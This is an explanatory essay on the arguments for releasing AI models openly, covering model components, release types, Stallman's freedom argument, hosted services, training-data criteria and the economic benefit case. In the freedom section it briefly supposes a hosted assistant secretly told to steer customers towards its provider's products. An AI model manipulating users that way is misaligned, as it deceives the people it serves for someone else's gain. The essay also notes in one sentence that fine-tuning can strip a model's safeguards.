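# Justifications for releasing AI models openly: freedom, benefit, liberty and company interest

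## What an open release is and how its defenders divided

An open release of an AI model publishes some or all of its parts so that people outside the organisation that built it can run, study or change it. Technology companies, start-ups, universities and public consortia all release models, but they publish different parts on different terms, and people call nearly all of these releases "open". Supporters of open release also disagree about why it matters. Some believe that users have a right to control the software they run, some that openness gives better results, and some that nobody has the right to stop a person from publishing or running a model.

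Most of the debate concerns language models, which take in text and produce text. Anyone can now download ones nearly as good as the best commercial models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put them about four months behind in September 2026. A month later, Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark Open, by some margin the strongest downloadable American model. Until that week, more than twenty downloadable Chinese models had outranked the best Western one.

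### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and calculating again. Its weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text until the model predicts well.

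Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, which keeps private data off other people's servers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions minority languages and medical note-taking as uses of fine-tuning, and warns that malicious users can also use it to remove a model's safeguards. Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads a program, because no clear link connects the numbers to the model's behaviour, as *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out. A person who changes a model therefore has to test it to find out what the change did.

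Weights are useless without inference code, the software that loads them and performs the calculation. This code has to fit the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments). *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose developers supply all of this, enough for a user to obtain the full set of probabilities for any input. Users of a closed model send text to a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and various filters, and receive only text in return. A competitor can still copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights by training another model on its outputs, a process called distillation.

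Weights and inference code let a person run the finished model, but making another one takes the training code and the training data. The training code filters and de-duplicates the raw text, runs the training, and carries out the later stages in which the model learns to follow instructions. Outsiders who have it can apply the developer's methods to different data. With the training data, they can search for copyrighted works and personal information, or check whether it contains benchmark questions, which would inflate the model's score. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list as open data if it is precise enough to rebuild most of the collection, but they consider it weaker because pages change and disappear.

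Documentation includes technical reports, evaluation results, and cards, which are short, standard descriptions of a model and its data. It helps users judge whether a model suits their purpose, though they mostly have to trust that the developer's account is accurate.

The licence sets the legal terms on which others may use all these files. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets people reuse a work with few conditions, including in products they sell and keep closed. Other licences contain use restrictions, which forbid certain purposes or users. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) measures a release's completeness by how many of seventeen parts the developer publishes, and calls the release open only if every published part carries a licence without use restrictions. Its lowest class includes the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, which are enough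 for people to modify a model and build on it. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the datasets and the weights from intermediate stages of training.

### Four kinds of release

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose developers publish everything. Four kinds of release matter most to the arguments about openness.

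| Kind of release | What outsiders receive | What they can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Use of the model through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with a fine-tuning service | Send requests and read the outputs, for as long as the provider allows | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Downloadable weights with conditions | Weights and inference code, under a licence with restrictions | Run, study and fine-tune the model within the licence's terms | Meta's Llama 4 |
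| Downloadable weights under a permissive licence | Weights and inference code, with few conditions | Run, study, fine-tune and resell the model for almost any purpose | OpenAI's gpt-oss, K2 Horizon |
| Full release | The weights and all the code, plus all or most of the training data | Study how the developer made the model, and train a new version | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 |

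The biggest step is from hosted access to downloadable weights. A provider can alter a hosted model, watch how people use it, or withdraw it, and a government can restrict access to it. Zingg and colleagues cite the US export controls that temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nobody can do any of this to weights that people have already downloaded. Websites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the files still has them. A developer who finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

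Licence conditions constrain users much less. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably respect such a clause, but a user who never intended to obey it risks little by downloading the weights.

Some releases are hard to rank from closed to open because they are open in some respects but not in others. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM, but under a licence with use restrictions, so the *Model Openness Framework* counts it as "source-available" rather than open. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, which belongs to a university in Abu Dhabi, released the six K2 Horizon models, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights each,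 all under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026), a German report published the next day, found no problems with the licence but noted that the promised training data was still missing.

Full releases are rare, and most have gaps. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Several models that Zingg and colleagues class as fully transparent also omit some data. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, for example, leaves out data that the company had no right to redistribute.

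The recipient of a full release can learn from it and build on it, but still has to trust that the published data and code produced the published weights. Publishing more would not remove this limit. With ordinary software, a sceptic can rebuild a program from its published code and compare the result with the official version bit by bit. Repeating the training of a large model costs too much for almost everyone, and because training involves chance, the same code and data would almost certainly yield different weights. Researchers have devised ways to verify training, but so far these work only for small models of about a billion weights.

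### From free software to open source

This debate takes its vocabulary from an older one about ordinary software. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and then translate it into an executable, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that in the 1950s users had direct access to source code and developers worked on it together. As software became a business, companies increasingly kept the source code to themselves and sold only the executable.

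On 27 September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that he would write a complete operating system called GNU and give it away. He started work in January 1984. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) wrote that the golden rule required him to share a program he liked with other people who liked it, and that he could not in good conscience sign a licence that prevented this. He later called his wording about giving GNU away careless. He had meant that nobody would have to pay for permission to use it, and he learned only afterwards to distinguish "free" as in liberty from "free" as in price. In the sense he settled on, a seller may charge for free software as long as every buyer may change it and pass it on.

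The 1983 announcement was mostly about what one programmer owed to others. The movement that grew out of it claimed more broadly that every user should be free to run a program, to study and change it, and to redistribute it with or without changes. To protect these freedoms, Stallman's project used a legal device called copyleft. If a programmer simply gives up copyright, a company can modify the program and sell the result as a closed product. Under copyleft, the programmer keeps the copyright and requires anyone who passes on the program, changed or not, to pass on the same freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes employers who would have preferred to sell an employee's improvements, but who released them once they learned that they could not legally distribute them any other way.

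Some companies worked hard to avoid this condition. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Unbundling AI Openness*, Apple helped develop LLVM, a set of tools for translating source code into executables, rather than accept the copyleft terms of GNU's equivalent.

The split in the movement began with Netscape, a company in difficulty. Its share of the browser market had shrunk to about 60 percent, as CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998) reported, and within a year browser sales had fallen from about 45 percent of its revenue to about 13 percent. On 22 January 1998 Netscape made the browser free of charge and promised to publish the next version's source code. Its press release, reprinted in Baker's *Anyone remember this?* (2008), gave commercial reasons. Outside programmers would improve the product, and a browser on more computers would help Netscape sell server software and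 build up its website business.

The promise set off a campaign. A small group of programmers and advocates met in California to discuss how to use the attention it had drawn, and settled on the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative (2006) dates the meeting to 3 February; Christine Peterson, who proposed the term, remembers 5 February. Netscape (1998) did not publish the code until 31 March. By then two of the campaigners, Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens, had founded the Open Source Initiative to promote and define the term.

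The participants explain the change of name differently. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson says that newcomers kept taking "free" to mean free of charge, and that politics played no part. The Open Source Initiative's own history mentions a wish to distinguish the business case from a label with a philosophical and political focus. Raymond, in *The Origins of `Open Source'*, more bluntly called the effort "in effect a marketing campaign" and judged that the old name had done the movement great damage. These accounts are compatible, since a term can be both confusing and politically awkward, and in all of them the campaigners wanted to win over business. Not all of the campaigners meant to abandon the older ideas. Perens, who saw the initiative as a way to introduce outsiders to free software, published a message in February 1999 titled *It's Time to Talk about Free Software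 Again*.

Even Stallman, who rejects the term "open source", concedes that it covers almost the same programs as "free software". One exception is the compiler Open Watcom, whose licence qualifies as open source but not as free because it does not let people make a modified version and use it privately. The two camps differ much more in their reasons. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman treats a closed program as a wrong done to its users, however well it works. A pure supporter of open source considers closed development an inferior way to make software, and so has no reason to refuse a closed program that turns out to be excellent.

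### Three arguments for release

This disagreement rarely affected what developers of ordinary software had to publish, since both camps wanted the source code under much the same licences. A language model has no single part equivalent to source code, so people who ask for an open model have to decide which parts to ask for, and that depends on why they want it open. Two of the reasons people give today come from the two camps of 1998, and a third concerns limits on the use of force.

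The freedom-based argument holds that users should have control over their own computing, whatever the practical results. On this view, a developer who offers a model but prevents people from running it independently, studying it, changing it or sharing it wrongs them, even if the model is cheap and good. Because the argument is about users' control, a closed model's better test scores do not refute it. A critic has to show that users have no such claim on developers, that someone else has a stronger claim, or that the files a developer can publish do not give users control.

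Under the benefit-based argument, a developer should release a model when doing so produces better results than the alternatives. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, whom Nobel and colleagues name among the champions of openness, has argued that open models speed up innovation, widen access and improve security. The argument is based on the interest of society as a whole, including people who never use a model but might suffer from someone else's use of it. Evidence can defeat the argument, for example by showing that hosted access would have brought the same gains, or that the marginal risk (the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible) outweighs them. Whether release is justified can also differ from one model to the next.

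According to the libertarian argument, no one, including a government, may forcibly stop people from publishing, obtaining or running a model. But the argument gives nobody a right to a developer's secrets, so on this view a company that keeps its weights private does nothing wrong. To refute the argument, a critic who predicts bad consequences would also have to show that publishing or running a model can itself violate another person's rights, or that preventing some harms justifies force against people who have not yet harmed anyone.

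## The freedom argument: control over one's own computing

Stallman worked out the freedom-based argument for ordinary programs, and its supporters now apply it to models. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Freedom means having control over one's own life.
2. People do much of what they do with programs, so their freedom depends on controlling the programs they use.
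3. If users do not control a program, it controls them, because it settles what their computers do.
4. Users cannot control a program that they are unable to study and change. Its developer can, and so has power over them through it.
5. Nobody should have that power over other people's computing.

He concludes that a developer who distributes a program without giving its users control treats them unjustly.

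Stallman's conclusion does not depend on developers abusing their power. He adds that power tempts them to mistreat people, and cites a directory that listed about 600 malicious functions in proprietary programs as of April 2023. One of his examples is a back door in Amazon's Kindle that can erase books. But the directory supports only the claim about temptation. Praising a company's conduct does not answer his argument, because a company that has never mistreated its users still has power over them.

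The third step is easier to attack. Someone who adds up bills with a proprietary calculator program, and could switch to another tomorrow, is hardly under anyone's control. The step is more convincing when switching is difficult or when users cannot check a program's results. Stallman partly concedes this when he writes that people deserve control all the more over programs they use for something important, yet he condemns every proprietary program, even trivial ones. A weaker version of the argument would still count against proprietary programs that people depend on, which may well include a language model that drafts their contracts or writes their code.

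Another reply is that users agree to the terms. Stallman answers that one person's agreement affects others. Skype, for instance, required both parties to a call to use it, and paying for a closed program rewards its developer for making more of them. Stallman also thinks it is better to break a promise not to share a program with a friend than to keep it. These points show that consent does not settle the whole matter, but they do not quite show that the developer wrongs a user who knew the terms and was content with them.

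The freedom argument does not create a general duty to publish. Stallman holds that developers must give users freedom with every copy they distribute, but that someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it entirely to itself misses a chance to do good but does no injustice. Its obligations begin when it offers the model to other people.

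### What control requires

Stallman numbers the freedoms from zero. The table lists what each one requires for an ordinary program and for a language model.

| Freedom | With an ordinary program | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0. To run it for any purpose | A copy, and a licence that forbids no purpose | The weights and inference code under such a licence |
| 1. To study it and change it | The source code, and permission to alter it | The weights and code, and permission to alter them; whether users also need the training data is in dispute |
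| 2. To pass on exact copies | Permission to copy | Permission to copy the weights and code |
| 3. To pass on changed versions | The source code, and permission to publish changes | Permission to publish altered weights and code, and the training data if freedom 1 needs it |

The first two freedoms give each user control over the program. The other two let users control it together, which matters because most people cannot program. A shopkeeper who dislikes how the accounting software rounds figures can use a version that somebody else has corrected.

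Some devices contain free programs but check for the manufacturer's signature and will not run an altered version. Stallman counts the copy on such a device as nonfree because its owner cannot usefully run a changed version, even though the licence allows people to write one.

Model weights are not source code, but the freedom argument applies to them in much the same way whether they count as software or only as data. Stallman extends his reasoning to recipes, dictionaries, fonts and circuit diagrams, since people use these for practical tasks too. When a programmer asked in August 2023 whether models were "just data" or more like an executable, Stallman (2023) replied that the question was not crucial, because models are part of the control over a system's behaviour and so ought to carry a free licence. In *Explain why freedom matters here*, a contributor to Debian, a volunteer project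 that distributes a free operating system, gives the example of software that moderates comments on a website. The model determines which comments the software rejects, even though it may look like a data file.

In 2023 Stallman knew of no model that met his standard. The ones he had heard of were either secret or under licences that restricted what people could use them for. People can now download models under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such restrictions. The harder problems that remain are models that people can use only through a server and the training data for models they can download.

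### A better program without the freedoms

Stallman tests people's commitment to freedom by imagining how they would respond to a closed program that is powerful and reliable. A pure open source enthusiast is surprised that it works so well without open development, and asks for a copy. Stallman thinks this reaction rewards the arrangement that takes freedom away. A free software activist admits that the program is attractive but refuses it, gets the work done some other way, and supports a project to write a free replacement.

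Anyone choosing between a closed model and a downloadable one faces a version of this test. The activist's answer is to refuse the closed model, which means giving up more the further the free alternative lags behind. Mozilla estimates the lag at four months, so a person who refuses closed models goes without the newest abilities for about that long. If the lag grew to several years, they would give up much more, but on Stallman's view refusing would still be the right choice.

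Stallman also questions whether a more powerful program is always a better one. People value power and reliability because they assume that a program serves its users. Some programs contain features that work against their users, such as digital restrictions management, which prevents people from copying or using films and books in ways the publisher has not approved. A more powerful and reliable version of these features restricts users more tightly and is harder to escape. Some open source supporters proposed developing such software openly so that outside programmers could improve it. Stallman replied that if the method worked, the result would be worse for everyone who had to use it.

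The same could happen with a model. If a provider secretly instructed its assistant to steer customers towards the provider's own products, a more capable assistant would steer them more persuasively, and they would be less likely to notice. However, the argument applies only to abilities used against the user. When a closed model gets better at translating letters, its users benefit, and Stallman needs his original argument about power to explain why they should still refuse it.

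Refusing to use closed models can also leave people with less control over their own devices. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, describes a growing number of reports of people breaking into their own devices after the makers had blocked them from installing modifications, nearly all with help from a language model. Gingerich, who works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, sees a huge number of problems with such models but finds the benefit to people's digital autonomy hard to ignore. If the model is closed, an owner who follows the activist's rule has to leave the device locked. A flat rule of refusal fits badly here because it keeps the owner from gaining the control it is meant to protect.

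### Models on someone else's server

People who use a closed model through an app never have a copy of it to study or change. Stallman addresses this situation with a separate argument about what he calls "Service as a Software Substitute" (SaaSS), which means using someone else's server for a task that one could in principle do by running a program oneself.

In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Stallman proposes a thought experiment to decide which computing is a person's own. Suppose a person had free programs for every part of a task, all the data it needs, and computers of any speed and capacity. If they could then do the whole task on those computers, without communicating with anybody else's, the computing is their own and they deserve to control it. Translating a text and retouching a photograph pass this test. Buying something from a shop does not, because the shop has to take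 part. Stallman also doesn't object to editing Wikipedia, which is a contribution to a joint project, or to searching the web, which means looking through a collection that somebody else assembled.

Most work that people give to a language model is their own computing in this sense. With the weights and a big enough computer, a person could have the model summarise a report or write a program without contacting anyone. In the 2023 exchange, Stallman therefore classed as SaaSS the models that people can use only on a server. Some providers train later models on their customers' conversations, but this does not change the classification, because the customers are using the model for their own work even if they also contribute to the provider's project.

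Stallman considers such a service even worse than a closed program, because its users don't even have the executable, have to send their data to the server, and cannot stop the operator from changing the software. He compares using one to running a proprietary program with spyware and a back door built in. The operator's government may also have power over the users of a hosted model, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

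Publishing the server's software does not solve the problem, because it gives control to the operator and not to the users. By this reasoning, a person who sends requests to a company's hosted copy of an open-weight model is using SaaSS just as much as a ChatGPT customer is. This seems too strict, because if several companies host the same model and customers can also download it, no host has as much power as the sole provider of a closed model. Customers still lack control over the computing a host does for them, but they can leave and use the same model elsewhere.

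Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's machines. Stallman (2023) likened this to writing a set of changes for a standard program. If customers could obtain the program, apply their changes and run the result, they would control that version, and under a suitable licence it would be free software. Since they can run the result only on the provider's servers, he regarded the arrangement as entirely service as a software substitute (SaaSS).

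Stallman makes no exception for people who lack a powerful enough computer, but he counts a rented machine as theirs for this purpose if they choose what software runs on it. A small firm can therefore load downloaded weights onto a rented server and remain in control in his sense. The server's owner might still read the firm's data, which Stallman treats as a separate question of security.

Under the server argument, a company wrongs its customers if it sells access to a model but keeps the weights. It could stop doing so by giving them copies or by closing the service. A company wrongs nobody if it keeps its model private or gives its users everything they need to control their own copies.

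### The demand for training data

On 22 October 2024, the Free Software Foundation published a preliminary answer on what developers must release for a machine learning application to be free. Stallman founded the foundation in 1985, and it maintains the definition of free software. Its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), reported a working group's conclusion that such an application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts also respect the four freedoms. The foundation uses "machine learning application" for any system with a trained model in it, and avoids "artificial intelligence" because it doubts that such systems have any intelligence.

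The foundation's executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, explained the reasoning at a conference in February 2025. Their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, state that users should receive all they need to control their computing, and should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. Their main example was bias. They argued that further training cannot remove a bias a model has learned from its data, so a user who wants to be rid of it has to start again with different data. They said they were not machine learning experts, and they listed this claim about bias among their open questions.

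FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes a statement in which the foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as personal medical records. The foundation would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The software in it would have to be free, and users would have to receive the application in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both. A hospital could use a model trained on other hospitals' scans if it received the model, the code and the means to continue training with its own scans, but a diagnostic service on the developer's server would not qualify.

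A defender of the Open Source Initiative's position, replying in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, found this a remarkable concession, because free software supporters normally equate "nonfree" with "wrong" and the foundation was now describing something as nonfree and acceptable. The defender's explanation was that data is not source code. A simpler explanation is that patients have their own claim, which is strong enough to override the user's. This limits the freedom-based argument, because once one group's interests can excuse withholding data, supporters need some way to decide whose interests count and how much. The Free Software Foundation's speakers at the conference had no general rule for this. When an audience member asked about a system for detecting child abuse images, which its developers could hardly train on public data, the speakers said they were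 still asking themselves the same question.

The speakers insisted, however, on keeping free and nonfree strictly separate, because they feared that a label such as "almost free" would weaken the standard. They also hoped that strictness would push developers to find methods that do not need private data. They suggested that a model could be "free but trapped" if the law alone prevented its developer from publishing the data. "Free but trapped" is an old phrase for free programs that ran only on the proprietary version of Java.

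The foundation set no deadline for final criteria. heise online's *Richard Stallman* reports that Stallman later said in a Munich talk that the criteria were close to release. A statement from April 2026 indicates what the foundation wants in the meantime. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation rejected licences with use restrictions and listed what users need to control their computing: complete training inputs, training configuration settings, the trained model and the software's source code.

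A month earlier the foundation had urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their models, training configurations and source code under a free licence. According to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), it did so because it believed that Anthropic's training data included a biography of Stallman under a copyleft licence. Unlike Stallman's argument, this one concerns what Anthropic might owe under that licence for using a book. As a legal claim, it would depend on whether a model is a derivative work of its training texts.

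Three days after the foundation's preliminary answer, a committee of the Software Freedom Conservancy published a more demanding ideal for a narrower class of systems, language models that help people write programs. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) sums it up as "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout", where FOSS stands for free and open source software. Everything needed to create the system, including the weights, would carry a free licence. The developer would identify all the training data, which anyone could download under a free licence. The system would also help users add the right licence notices, since models sometimes repeat training data word for word.

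The committee knew of no system that came close to its ideal, and said that the public could not reproduce any of the available ones. It meant the statement as an aspiration rather than a definition, because it thought that earlier responses to new technology had set a bare minimum that companies then used to make their products look respectable. The statement departs from Stallman in two respects. Its ideal system would never help anyone write proprietary software, and a licence that enforced this would violate freedom 0. It also describes sharing generally useful technical information as something activists regard as a moral imperative, whereas Stallman allows a programmer to keep a program private. In June 2026, Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) announced advice for free software contributors who use existing systems, and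 referred to "extremely difficult dilemmas".

### Retraining that almost nobody can afford

The right to retrain a large model may seem empty if almost no user can afford to do it. Programmers raised this problem as early as 2021, when GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. *GitHub is my copilot* (Kelling, 2021) called the product "service as a software substitute" (SaaSS). Another developer replied that free software would not be enough, because even if everything were published, an ordinary programmer could not afford the storage and processors to retrain the model.

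Supporters can reply that few people could rewrite a web browser either, yet its source code protects everyone who uses it, because some group can change it and share the new version. A university or a consortium could do the same for a model. The foundation's speakers added that large language models are a special case, since many machine learning systems are small and have manageable data. They did not want to lower a standard meant to last forty years because of how companies build one kind of model today.

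Stallman's view of locked devices seems to count against this reply, since there he considers permission worthless without the practical ability to use it. But manufacturers lock devices deliberately, whereas a model's developer doesn't impose the high price of processors on its users. The distinction is fair because the argument is directed against one party's power over another. The claim becomes narrower, though, because for the largest models, published data gives control only to a few well-funded organisations, and ordinary users benefit only if one of these wants the same changes as they do. Individuals gain more from searching the data, which needs no retraining.

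### Whether data is source code

The other dispute is about whether users need the training data. People often change models without it by fine-tuning the weights. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argues in *Training data access* that a trained model is not analogous to an executable, because its operations are exactly defined even if nobody knows the data. On this view, the weights are the form in which people work on a model, and a developer who publishes them has withheld nothing comparable to source code.

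The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in FOSS Force, takes the opposite view. He argues that neural networks are programmed through training, so the data is the source code, and a definition of open source AI that permits secret data makes no sense. Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, also wants to treat data as source code.

For the foundation, Kooyman and Siewicz instead state that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code, and they ask for the data because users need it for control. This position is stronger because it does not depend on stretching the meaning of "source code". Freedom 1 covers both studying and changing a program. Weights are enough for many changes, and fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model, but weights are much less useful for study. The owner of the website with the comment filter can test the model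 on sample comments and discover that it rejects a certain dialect, but needs the training examples to find out whether the people who labelled them had marked that dialect as abusive.

How much this matters is a question of degree, which is awkward for a foundation that recognises only free and nonfree. Even free software developers disagree about it. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a discussion among Debian's developers, Stefano Zacchiroli calls non-open data "less nasty" than nonfree code. According to the reply, Debian is unusual in requiring everything it distributes to be free. Many other distributors of free software apply the rule only to executable code, and accept a free game with nonfree pictures and sounds. Unlike a game's pictures, however, training data shapes nearly everything a model does, so the movement's past tolerance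 of nonfree data does not show that it should tolerate nonfree training data.

### Harm to people other than the user

Freedom 0 covers every purpose, including bad ones, and the people whom a user defrauds or defames never agreed to that use. FOSS Force's *Richard Stallman Talks Red Hat, AI, and Ethical Software Licenses* reports that Stallman said in a 2023 talk that the law should prohibit harmful uses such as deepfakes. He opposed having developers prohibit them through licences, because he thought licences were too weak and private parties should not make rules for everybody else. When asked about environmental damage in 2025, the foundation's speakers answered that even a limit they personally favoured would make an application nonfree.

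A reader commenting on the report of Stallman's talk objected that copyleft licences also restrict people, so by Stallman's own standard only permissive licences should be legitimate. But copyleft leaves people free to run a program for any purpose, and its conditions apply when they pass the program on, to protect the next person's control over it. A use restriction, by contrast, lets the developer decide what the user may do.

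Stallman's answer works best when a court can identify the offender and punishment deters others. It is weaker when the harm is one that no penalty could put right, or when the offender is anonymous or abroad, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have them. Determining how often released models have caused such harm requires evidence that the freedom argument does not provide.

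The argument also doesn't require anyone to publish a dangerous model, since a developer who keeps it private wrongs nobody. But Stallman does rule out the compromise many developers of closed models have chosen, which is to withhold the weights, sell access through a server and watch for misuse. A developer who accepts his reasoning and believes a model's weights are too dangerous to release would have to stop offering the model to the public altogether.

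## The benefit argument: cheaper, better and more competitive AI

Anyone who defends open models by their results has to show that those results are better. For ordinary software, the best-known attempt is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* by Eric Raymond (1997), a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative. Raymond tried to explain how several thousand part-time programmers around the world had produced Linux, the operating system that now runs most web servers. He had believed that such complex software had to be built by a few experts working in isolation until it was ready, like a cathedral. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, instead published unfinished versions, sometimes more than one a day, and took corrections from anyone.

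Raymond's explanation was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A fault that baffles one programmer will be obvious to somebody if enough people look. Each tester uses the program differently and so finds different faults. Testers who have the source code also write more useful reports, because they may be able to name the faulty line, while customers of a closed program often leave out what the developer needs to reproduce a crash. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder than fixing it.

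Large teams normally lose a lot of time to coordination. N programmers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to consult each other, so a hundred programmers form 4,950 pairs. Raymond argued that open projects avoid most of this coordination because outside contributors work on separate faults and deal only with a small core group, typically one to three people.

In 1996 he tried the method on an email program, later called fetchmail. He published a new version at least every ten days or so, and his mailing list of testers grew to nearly 300. Their reports often included fixes, and one user sent the code for what became the program's most important feature. The trial shows that the method can work for a small program with an experienced leader, but not that it beats closed development, because nobody built the same program that way for comparison.

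### Why weights are harder to repair than code

Suppose a user notices that a downloaded model miscalculates children's drug doses. In an ordinary program, a programmer could find the faulty line, correct it and send the correction to the project's maintainers, who could read and test it before adding it to the official version. Nobody can find such a line in a model's weights. The user can fine-tune the model on correct examples, but the developer could not read the resulting change to the weights before accepting it.

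*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) concludes that open-weight models have no real equivalent of the pull request, a proposed change that a project can merge into its code. The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly contribute changes to Linux that support their own products, and all Linux users receive them. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model ends up with a separate version, and has to repeat the fine-tuning when the developer releases a better model.

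Programmers who dislike a project's direction can also fork it, which means starting a rival version from the same code. Nobel and colleagues argue that releasing only a model's weights doesn't allow this. Nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because the training data was missing and the weights only fit one architecture. A full release removes this obstacle for anyone who can afford to train a model.

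Only the fault-finding part of Raymond's process carries over to models. Thousands of users can report a model's mistakes, and its developer can try to correct them in the next version, but this is also true of closed models. Raymond's method works better for the code around a model. The economists Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, mention vLLM, an open source program that many companies use to run models for their customers.

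Supporters of open models therefore rely mostly on other benefits. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growing use of open models to cost, privacy, security, and the ability to audit and modify them. Much of the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the conclusion. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness and urges companies to own their AI instead of renting it. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) summarises a review of economic benefits that Meta commissioned, and Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects.

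### Lower cost

Ordinary open source software has saved companies a great deal of money, though the amount is uncertain. In January 2024 The Stack, a technology news site, reported an estimate by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou that recreating the most widely used open source programs would cost $4.15 billion, but that the programs are worth up to $8.8 trillion to the companies that use them. The economists also estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger estimate.

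The estimate of trillions assumes that every company would have to replace the software separately. Without open source, a few vendors would more likely have written each program once and sold it to everybody, so the true saving is probably much smaller. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, called the study fundamentally flawed and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, about 5 percent of developers accounted for 96 percent of the value to users, which fits Raymond's small core groups better than his crowd of contributors.

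Copying a model's weights costs no more than copying any other file, but running a large model requires expensive processors, so most customers save money through competition between companies that host the model. Once a developer publishes the weights under a suitable licence, any company with enough processors can host the model and sell access to it. The hosts all offer the same model, so they compete on price and speed, and the price falls towards the cost of the computing. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle compares these hosts to Red Hat, a company that sells support for Linux, because customers get an open product and someone else is responsible for keeping it running.

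Nagle and Yue tested this with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market. In September 2025, sixteen hosts offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five providers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. That summer customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Open models with more hosts tended to have lower prices, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts explains little of the variation in their prices.

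The two economists then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model and each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. If they found one, they counted all of the closed model's usage as moving to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the candidates. The median saving was about 70 percent of OpenRouter's revenue, or $24.8 billion when scaled up to the whole market in 2025.

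This figure is an upper estimate of what customers lost. It accounts only for price and benchmark scores, not for factors such as reliability or the trouble of rewriting software for a different model, and it assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical. Nagle and Yue also concede that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. They estimated that if open models vanished, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, because cheap closed substitutes existed. This second estimate is closer to what open models were already saving customers, and it is at most a twentieth of the first.

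In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. It also found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months, though it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to openness. But on 16 August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Its customers could look for a cheaper host, but no host can charge below cost for long.

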